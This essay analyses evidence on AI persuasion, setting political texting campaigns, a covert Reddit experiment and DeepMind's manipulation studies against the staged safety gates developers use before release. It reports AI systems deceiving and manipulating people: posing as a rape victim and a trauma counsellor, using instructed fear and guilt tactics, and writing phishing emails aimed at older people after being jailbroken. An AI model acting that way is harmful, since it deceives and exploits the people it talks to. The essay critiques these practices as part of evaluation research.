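The Wisconsin numbers come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The group texted voters it had classed as undecided, on behalf of a liberal judge who won easily. It had no published control group, so we can't tell from her win whether the chatbot had any effect. The third row comes from CBS News by way of Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), which explains that "stayed" means an hour or more.

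Vector Political's figures are harder to reconcile. The firm told NPR, for *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that 5% to 10% of people respond and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At that response rate, 2.5 million texts to different people would have produced at least 125,000 responses, but the firm counts only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Perhaps it texted the same people several times, or doesn't count a reply of "stop" as a conversation.

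The Washington campaign's donation rate also depends heavily on who is counted. According to CMOtech, the companies involved say that nearly 14% of those who engaged became donors. If "engaged" meant the 2% of 71,000 people who replied, or about 1,420 people, there would have been nearly 200 donors, but the campaign received only 115 contributions. "Engaged" must therefore mean a smaller group, at most about 820 people. Of everyone texted, 0.16% gave money.

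The 1.7% reply rate can be used to roughly estimate a campaign's overall effect. If a campaign texts 100,000 people, 1,700 reply and 170 to 340 stay for a long conversation. Suppose the conversation raises support among them by 10 percentage points, within the range of 6 to 20 points that Chen and colleagues measured immediately after chats in their second experiment. The chatbot then changes the minds of 17 to 34 people, and about half of that effect may be gone within weeks.

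Small effects on the others could easily outweigh this. If people who replied but soon left shifted by 2 points, that would add about 30 more votes. If the first text alone moved the 98,300 people who never replied by a twentieth of a point, it would add about 49. The text could also lose votes by annoying people. One Ohio voter told NPR that the stream of political texts makes her "super, super annoyed".

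The low reply rate is also weak evidence about the AI's skill, because the AI usually hasn't sent a message when people decide whether to reply. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and that the AI takes over once somebody answers. A chatbot that introduces itself as a chatbot, as the Wisconsin assistant did, might put off some people who would have answered a volunteer, but measuring that would require randomly varying the introduction.

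This order of events would suit an experiment in which a campaign texts everyone the same opening, then randomly assigns the people who reply to either a persuasive chatbot or one that only answers practical questions about voting. If 10% to 20% of repliers stay in the conversation and shift by 10 points, the average difference between the two groups, counting all repliers, is 1 to 2 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power would require between 9,800 and 39,000 repliers per arm, or 1.2 to 4.6 million texts in total at a reply rate of 1.7%. Firms already work at that scale. Comparing the chatbot with human texters would require about four times as many people if the chatbot's advantage over them were half its effect.

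The campaign would still need to survey repliers afterwards to learn what they think, and many will ignore that too. Randomising the first text instead and comparing everyone who received it would be impractical for measuring the effect of the long conversations, because detecting a change of 34 votes in 100,000 takes about 34 million people per arm.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion outside the laboratory by having GPT-4o post under anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, without the members' knowledge. Members of this Reddit forum state an opinion, invite others to change it, and publicly award a "delta" to comments that succeed. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article from the research organisation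 Forethought.

The experiment didn't use paid participants, but people who post on the forum have still volunteered, because they ask for counterarguments and promise to read them. They have already agreed to engage with the message, which 98% of texted voters don't do. They may also hold their opinions loosely, or at least want to look open-minded in public.

The comparison with human users has its own selection effects. Human members choose which posts to answer. Some may write only about subjects they know well, which raises their success rate, while others post one-line jokes, which lowers the human baseline. Software can also answer within minutes, while the poster is still reading. A delta requires the poster to come back and write something, so a person who read a comment, changed her mind and logged off is counted the same as one who never saw it.

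Comments can also disappear. If 100 comments earn ten deltas and moderators delete 20 that earned none, the success rate among visible comments rises from 10% to 12.5%. A fair rate would count every comment the AI posted, and a fair comparison with humans would randomly assign each post to a human or the AI before either had read it.

In OpenAI's own test, raters put GPT-4o's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Linch takes the gap between this and the Reddit result as a sign that laboratory tests fail to draw out the model's full ability. That may be right, but the same skill could produce both numbers, because OpenAI ranked arguments and the Reddit figure ranks users. Suppose that differences between authors explain 15% of the variation in how persuasive comments are, while the topic, the reader and luck explain the rest. An author whose typical comment beats 78%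 of comments would then be better than about 98% of authors.

The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The researchers manipulated people who had not agreed to take part and had no chance to refuse. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Anyone who replied to those accounts was confiding in or arguing with an invented person. The team dropped the study after a backlash.

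Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but finds it more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will lie too. The point about tactics is fair, but researchers don't necessarily need unwitting subjects to study them. In the week-long texting study by Gressel and colleagues, the AI also lied about what it was, but the participants had agreed to a study and learned the truth at the end. That protects people better, but the results again come from volunteers.

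### Why the laboratory and the field disagree

Tadepalli considers experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer their attention, treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and probably don't hold their views very strongly, or they wouldn't have signed up. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise calls persuading people the easy part and getting their attention the hard part. The *Levers* researchers anticipated this, according to the University of Oxford, and thought that people's willingness to hold long, effortful political conversations might limit the effect outside the laboratory.

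Simon cites that study's finding that conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single static messages. A leaflet or post would make up the difference by reaching just over one and a half times as many people. It is not unusual for one to reach a hundred times as many people as a chat they have to opt into.

The claim about attention has good support, including the difference Chen and colleagues found between Prolific and Meta users. The claim about weak beliefs has less support. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbot raised support for immigrant tuition by 16.9 points among people who didn't initially support it, compared with 20.3 points in the full sample. So the effect doesn't depend on people already agreeing. But someone can oppose a policy without caring much about it, and the analysis didn't separate mild opponents from committed ones.

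Tadepalli also offers evidence from whole elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a poor test of chatbots, because the money went to advertisements rather than conversations, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. The absence of a late swing is also what we would expect if the experiments are right. At the rates worked out above, texting ten million people would lead to long conversations that change 1,700 to 3,400 minds, too few for any poll to detect.

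The same goes for foreign influence operations. Tadepalli notes that none of the five in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Almost nobody read the posts, so we can't tell how persuasive they would have been to people who did.

Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's persuasive ability is somewhere between that of the median human and the median professional. Linch disagrees with Hackenburg and colleagues partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies, whereas the experiments measured one conversation on a set topic. An AI could outperform a champion debater in such a conversation but still be worse than an ordinary salesperson at starting one.

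Linch also lists reasons to distrust the field record, and there are others. Most of the published numbers come from firms selling the service, and Vector Political's Marty Santalucia told NPR that their clients don't like going public. The field record also lags behind new models. The Reddit accounts ran on GPT-4o, and the Meta invitations led to models from early 2025. Experiments lag too, but a field campaign takes longer because a vendor must first build a product and a cautious politician must buy it.

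Texting may also remove much of what makes an AI persuasive. The firm Convos has its chatbots introduce themselves, say a sentence and ask a question, and its Wisconsin assistant drew only on information from the group that sponsored it. In the laboratory, an AI limited to human speed and length was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. A campaign also can't rely on the best instruction from an old experiment. In their August 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to rely on information, the tactic that had worked best in the *Levers* study, cut its effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

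The biggest omission from the field record is people who start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, through an hours-long discussion of every race on his ballot. No campaign texted him, so he appears in none of the counts above. According to Pew figures quoted by NPR, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them.

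Someone like Johnson does receive the message, but the laboratory results don't carry over to him either, because they measure an AI instructed to win people over to one side. ChatGPT told Johnson that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views, and he described it as a people pleaser. Rafael Batista, a researcher quoted by NPR, worries that such a chatbot reinforces a voter's existing leaning and makes her more confident without teaching her much. A test that measures only movement towards a fixed position would not detect this effect.

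Campaigns can still reach these voters indirectly. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on researchers who asked chatbots about the two candidates for Senate in Georgia. The answers kept citing Jon Ossoff's website because its pages on the issues were detailed and clearly labelled. Whether that changes votes is unknown, but a study could test it by recruiting people who already plan to ask a chatbot about their ballot and randomly giving half of them a conventional voter guide instead.

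The low field numbers and the high laboratory numbers mostly don't contradict each other, because few people in texting campaigns receive the message, while many people in the experiments who receive one accept it. No published texting campaign has randomised its repliers to test whether they would respond as paid volunteers do.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

Researchers often try to close part of this gap with statistics. Reweighting estimates the effect separately for each type of person in the experiment, then averages those effects using each type's share of the population of interest:

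effect in the population = sum over types of (share of the population × effect on that type)

Suppose 80% of an experiment's participants are loosely attached to a party and shift by 12 points, while the other 20% are strongly attached and shift by 2. The average effect is 10 points. In a country where half of voters are strongly attached, it would be 7.

The hard part is choosing which population to weight the experiment to. An evaluator who wants to predict the effect of a texting campaign should weight it to resemble the people who reply and stay, because only they have the conversation. If 80% of them are strongly attached partisans who enjoy a political argument, the effect falls to 4 points, and the estimate falls from 17 to 34 people per 100,000 to between 7 and 14. Weighting to the whole electorate would miss this drop, but few campaigns publish enough about the people who reply for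 evaluators to weight to them instead.

Chen and colleagues show how much reweighting a sample can change a comparison. A technical fault replaced their human video about the minimum wage with a blank page, so they used the 2025 study's result for a similar advertisement, which had moved opinion by 9.7 points. When they reweighted that study's sample to match their own on ten traits measured before treatment, the estimate fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, so the reweighting nearly doubled the AI's lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

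That is a large change for two samples whose averages, according to the paper, differed only slightly. The standard error also halved, from 1.6 points to 0.8, although weighting usually makes an estimate less precise. The AI was ahead with or without the weighting, but the size of its lead on this issue depends on the adjustment, which warrants some caution. The immigration result needs no such adjustment because the video and the chatbots drew on the same participants.

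Like weighting for drop-out, reweighting can't correct for an unmeasured trait, such as volunteers' extra curiosity, or represent people who are entirely absent from the sample. Chen and colleagues put Prolific's active American membership at around 110,000. A 60-year-old Republican who joins a survey site and chats with an AI for a dollar or two may be a poor stand-in for one who would never do either.

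Weighting also can't correct for forced exposure. In the second of the 2025 experiments, people had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds before they could move on, so a weighted result still estimates the effect of a message that people couldn't skip. Evaluators have to measure reception separately in the field, for the same types of people where possible, so that they can multiply each type's reception rate by the effect measured for that type before averaging. This avoids the error in the attentive-voter example.

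The team could at least test whether reluctance matters by inviting similar people at randomly chosen levels of pay and comparing the average effect on those who join at each level. If the effect falls as higher pay brings in more reluctant people, people who wouldn't join for any payment would probably shift even less, and the team can't estimate how much less using weights built from the volunteers.

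## Using staged results to decide whether a model is dangerous

Developers usually decide whether to release a model before anyone has field results for it, so they depend on pre-release tests. Those tests come in stages too, and if a developer clears a model at an automated check, it never reaches a trial with people.

### How a model gets cleared early

According to Gausen, the most common tests of AI influence are automated, such as refusal checks and conversations with simulated users, because teams can run them regularly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) bases a safety judgement on a single automated test, the game MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword within 15 turns. The first model can't use the word itself, and it loses if its opponent guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, down from 13% for the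 earlier Grok 4. xAI concluded that a model this poor at a "particularly simple" benchmark did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion.

That conclusion follows only if the game is an easier version of the dangerous task. Tricking a chatbot into saying a word requires little of the factual argument that persuaded people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and none of the trust that romance scammers build over weeks. A model that does badly at the game could still be good at changing a voter's mind. And 8% may not even be a poor score, because there is no human score to compare it with.

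Other automated tests measure whether a model will try to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models complied with almost no requests to argue for things like radicalisation, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request in the test. A gate on willingness would stop Gemini 3 Pro and clear the GPT and Claude models. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind had cleared Gemini 3 Pro because it changed people's minds too little to reach the company's threshold. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how easily a malicious user can get persuasive text and the second concerns how well the text works. A model that refuses extreme requests could still be very persuasive on an ordinary political question.

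Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out a longer series of gates. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release. A later version gets another only if it has meaningful new capabilities or better performance, and the company believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To judge whether a version has improved, the company looks at factors such as the version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may also run light versions of its danger tests.

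A model can become more persuasive without improving on general benchmarks, so a gate based on size and general ability could miss the change. Gausen reports that her team used extra training to make small, openly available models as persuasive as frontier ones.

Mistakenly clearing one model can also clear later ones. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), when a model stays below the company's alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either.

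### Thresholds and baselines

Google DeepMind calls its danger thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, to the point where one could reasonably expect additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and defines it without a numerical cutoff. It looks more closely at a model that reaches a lower alert threshold.

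Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company used a staged test to assess a release. Of the 610 British participants, 421 chatted with an AI instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. The other 189 read flashcards arguing one side of the issue. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but it did not differ significantly from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the results were not near the alert threshold.

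The two groups add up to 610, the number of people reported as enrolled, so either nobody left or the 610 are only the people who finished. The comparison with the older model is also weak evidence that the two models are equally manipulative. Even if 421 people talked to each model, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 10 percentage points, or about 14 points on a measure that used only half of those people.

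For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reports only a maximum odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The odds are the share of people who change their minds divided by the share who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds with the AI divided by the odds with the cards. A ratio of 3.6 could mean that the share who change their minds rises from 17% to 42%, or from 2% to 7%. The model card gives neither the alert threshold nor the number of participants. In a study the size of the November one, the 95% interval for a ratio of 3.6 on a belief measure would be roughly 2 to 6.

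The choice of baseline can matter more than sample size. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports click rates of 12% for ordinary control phishing emails, 54% for emails written by human experts and 54% for fully automated AI emails. The AI's uplift is 42 percentage points over the control emails and zero over the experts. A "world without generative AI" contains both leaflets and skilled fraudsters, so a framework needs to specify which of them the AI would replace.

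Not every developer has a threshold for persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, to be handled instead through usage rules and misuse investigations. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it judged that the risk was not yet understood well enough.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three risk zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine release, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and those in the red zone should not go ahead until developers reduce the risk. The lab tested 18 models and put most in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation.

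### DeepMind's study of 10,101 people

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published a much larger test of Gemini 3 Pro. They ran separate experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762), nine in all.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a cautious fund and a risky one. The software then assigned about a third of them to read cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with an AI that had a hidden goal. Half of these conversations used an AI instructed not to deceive or invent facts, and the other half used one instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to take two actions, such as signing a petition and giving up part of a bonus.

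A belief counted as strengthened if someone who already leaned towards the persuader's side moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale. It counted as flipped if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint. The published counts give these success rates:

| Outcome | Topic | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
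| | Finance | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| | Health | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Belief flipped | Policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| | Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| | Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Signed petition or sought advice | Policy | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| | Finance | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| | Health | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Committed money | Policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| | Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| | Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

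The AI instructed to manipulate did significantly better than the cards on seven of the 12 outcomes. The other version did better on six and worse on one, strengthening beliefs about health.

Relative to the cards, the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, as Akbulut and colleagues conclude. But the manipulative AI strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The odds ratio is 1.04 for health and 4.76 for finance because the health cards were so persuasive. Those cards presented their arguments as reviews from focus groups, while the finance cards presented them as analysts' views, which the researchers acknowledge may explain part of the difference. A developer who treated the odds ratio as a property of the model could wrongly conclude that the model has little influence over people's health choices.

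These results also bear on the earlier release decision. In the November test, people were asked to sign petitions and donate to causes, much like in the policy experiments here, where the highest odds ratio was 2.10. The odds ratio of 4.76 in finance is well above the 3.6 in the model card. Whether testing finance before release would have changed the decision depends on an alert threshold that isn't in the company's reports.

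Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 tests. But those tests combine people who talked to the AI with people who read the cards, so they show only that outcomes were more or less common in India, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the AI. To find out whether the AI has more influence in India, the team would need to measure the difference in outcomes between the AI and card groups in each country, then compare those differences.

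All 10,101 people appear in the outcome tables, so the total apparently counts only people who finished. The three arms are about equal in size in two topics, but the finance tables contain 1,020 people who read cards and 1,144 and 1,145 who talked to the two versions of the AI. If each person were equally likely to be assigned to each arm, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. It may have happened because more people abandoned the cards.

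Drop-out on that scale probably wouldn't overturn the finance result. Among the people in the tables, the share who committed money was 10 percentage points higher with the manipulative AI than with the cards. If equal numbers started and about 11% more of the card group left, Lee bounds would put that difference between 6 and 18 points. For the other AI version, the difference from the cards would be between 3 and 15 points, and sampling error could take the lower bound below zero.

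The design may also have made persuasion easier than it is in ordinary life. Participants in the policy experiments couldn't leave the browser window, because the researchers didn't want them to discover that the charities were invented. Someone using a chatbot at home can look up claims they doubt. King likewise cautions that behaviour in this controlled setting doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

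### Why manipulative behaviour is a poor gate

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check the AI's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. It detected at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. A gate set at 10% of replies would have flagged the first version and cleared the second, even though the two did about equally well on all four policy outcomes.

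These were two sets of instructions for the same model, so the result doesn't prove that the gate would fail when comparing different models. In its release test of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind found that the model used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no evidence that it was better at changing minds. That comparison could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, so it is only weak evidence that the gate would fail between models.

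Manipulative instructions did seem to help elsewhere. In finance and health, the AI with these instructions did significantly better than the version without them on three of eight outcomes, including flipped beliefs about health (55% against 41%). The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so nobody knows whether the tactics made the difference.

The policy conversations are weak evidence for a gate that counts some tactics and ignores others. Participants were less likely to change their minds when the AI had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it had blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. But the AI may have appealed to fear because a participant was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it worked. The researchers treat these associations as exploratory, did not correct for the number they tested,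 and revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

The automated judge is another source of error. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases. The models closest to a threshold may have the most borderline replies.

Developers have good reason to measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, because manipulation is harmful even when it fails and a developer can train a model to use it less. But a low count doesn't justify skipping a trial with people.

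### When another model plays the participant

Akbulut and colleagues had a second model play the participant so they could collect more conversations than they could with people. This also let them test more aggressive instructions than would have been acceptable with people. The AI used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate and 22.3% when given only a goal. Both rates are more than twice those in conversations with people. The two settings rank in the same order with people, so simulated participants may be useful for ranking settings, but the goal-only setting would exceed a 20% threshold in simulation and not with people.

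The researchers used the simulated conversations to study the AI's behaviour, not as evidence that it had persuaded anyone, because the participants' instructions affected how they responded to it. One simulated participant knew little about the topic and had "a tendency to accept" the AI's advice, while another was an expert who resisted it. If a participant like the first one changes its mind, much of that change is due to its instructions.

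Shanghai AI Lab more broadly counts shifts in "human or model opinions" as persuasion, including in tests where another model plays the voter. These tests are quick and pose no risk to participants. But a simulated voter has no past votes to be consistent with and no friends who will later argue with it. It may change its opinion because it was trained to be agreeable, so the test could overstate how well the tested model would persuade people. The test could also understate this if the simulated voter sticks to an opinion in its instructions that a real person would have reconsidered.

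A team can test its simulation by running several models against both simulated and real participants and checking whether the rankings agree. The team should include models that did badly in simulation.

### Phishing emails sent to older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, connected tests of models with a test on people. They first checked whether six models would write scam messages aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Heiding and Lermen then sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on a link.

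| Source of emails | Emails sent | Clicks | Rate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 91 | 8 | 8.8% | 4.5% to 16.4% |
| Grok | 83 | 3 | 3.6% | 1.2% to 10.1% |
| Claude | 22 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.8% to 21.8% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| GPT | 33 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 10.4% |

The emails in the table add up to 269, one more than the total the researchers report.

Several kinds of selection happened before those clicks. The results could include a model's emails only if it complied with the request to write them, and none came from Gemini, the sixth model. Different models may have produced different kinds of email, so one model's offer of free coffee might have been compared with another's duller message. The volunteers had also agreed to take part in a study about emails, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more cautious than usual.

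The trial therefore can't rank the models. Meta's model got eight clicks from 91 emails and GPT got none from 33, but an exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.11. Getting no clicks from 33 emails also doesn't show that a model is harmless, since the data are compatible with one click in every ten. The 11% figure doesn't measure uplift, because no volunteers received scam emails written by people. It shows that AI-written emails can get clicks from older people, though clicking a link is several steps short of losing money.

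Refusals offer less protection when an attacker can easily try again. Suppose two models each write emails that 9% of recipients click, but one model agrees to 90% of requests and the other to 10%. For every 100 requests, the first gets about eight clicks and the second about one. An attacker who repeats each refused request ten times, with little effort, can nearly close that gap. Heiding and Lermen add that criminals can try many models and emails on small groups and send only the best emails widely. A safety test that averages over all emails would underestimate how often such an attacker succeeds.

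### Selection in trials of programming and biology

Trials outside persuasion have had similar problems. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, explains why it stopped trusting its trial of AI coding tools. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether an experienced programmer could use AI. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without it, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. This happened before random assignment, so the comparison stayed fair for the remaining tasks, but it probably left out those where AI helped most. If AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and does nothing for the rest, it saves 20% overall. If programmers hold back half of those 40, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. A persuasion trial could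 have the same problem if people who rely on a chatbot for advice refused to join because they might be assigned to a human.

The biology trial shows that a final stage few people complete can reveal little about a model's effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, or about nine people in total. The AI group did better at growing cells, an earlier task (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Someone judging by completion alone would find no uplift, but the data are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate by as much as 9 percentage points or raising it by as much as 6, which would nearly double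 it. Google DeepMind used preliminary results from a similar randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro, although the participants had used earlier models.

### Comparing a threshold with an estimate or a bound

A threshold doesn't determine a decision until the developer specifies which number to compare with it. In the earlier drop-out example, 27% of the 1,000 people assigned to the AI complied, compared with 20% of the 1,000 assigned to the human. Suppose the developer must add safeguards if the AI leads the human by at least 6 points.

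| Number compared with the threshold | Value in points | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gap among those who finished | 5 | Release |
| End-to-end gap | 7 | Add safeguards |
| Lower 95% limit of the end-to-end gap | 3.3 | Release |
| Upper 95% limit of the end-to-end gap | 10.7 | Add safeguards |
| Lower Lee bound | −3.75 | Release |
| Upper Lee bound | 8.75 | Add safeguards |

The end-to-end gap measures total harm, so a developer who used the first row instead would release a model that crosses the threshold.

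Choosing between the lower and upper limits means deciding whether a study must show that the model is dangerous or that it is safe. A developer that compares the lower limit with the threshold will release the model unless there is strong evidence of danger. This rewards small studies, because their intervals are wider. With 100 people per arm and the same rates, the interval would run from about −5 to 19 points, and even an end-to-end gap of 15 points would usually fail to trigger safeguards. Using the upper limit instead gives a developer with a safe model a reason to recruit more people.

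The rule Google DeepMind describes in its November report is closer to the upper limit. If the company can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it says so and adds safeguards. Its published manipulation results are harder to check against that rule, because finding no significant increase over an older model doesn't rule out a dangerous increase.

### The costs of false alarms and false clearances

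If wrongly releasing a dangerous model would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly restricting a safe one, a developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. In general, the cut-off is the harm from wrongly restricting a safe model divided by the sum of the harms from the two errors.

The same calculation shows when an automated test is good enough to clear a model. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous and the test wrongly flags 20% of safe models. If the test catches 80% of dangerous models, a model that it doesn't flag has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous, and the developer can release it. If the test catches only 40%, the chance is 7.7%, which is too high, so the model should go on to a trial with people. Nobody has published what share of dangerous persuaders a test like the codeword game would catch.

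After a false alarm, safeguards that make a model less persuasive could also weaken chatbots that talk people out of conspiracy theories, and a delay would keep a useful product from its users. But an alarm at an early gate can instead send the model to a human trial, which is cheap for short conversations. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, 610 half-hour sessions cost about £3,700, before fees and staff time. That is very little for a company training frontier models, so an early gate for persuasion should let a model skip the human trial only if it is clearly harmless. Requiring more evidence of danger before a trial is easier to justify when the trial needs weeks of contact or professional human persuaders.

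The harm from a false clearance depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have downloaded, so a model with downloadable weights should need stronger evidence before release. Google DeepMind argues against very costly security for manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Slow harm gives people more time to respond only if they notice it. People may never find out that a chatbot manipulated them, and the campaigns that use chatbots on voters have published no randomised results.

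When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind may change the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. Sometimes that will be right, since early thresholds are guesses. But a company that moves a threshold after seeing which model crossed it has an interest in the outcome. Outsiders could judge whether the change was justified if the company published the threshold beforehand, along with the baseline and the rule for handling missing participants.

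Developers could also send a random sample of the models they clear early to human trials, just as a staged experiment can carry forward some of the people who fail a gate. With few models, this wouldn't give a precise estimate of how often the early test clears a dangerous model. If 17 trials found no dangerous model, up to about 16% of the cleared models could still be dangerous. But each trial would measure how persuasive a low-scoring model is, and after a dozen or so the developer would have some idea whether the early test predicts persuasion at all.
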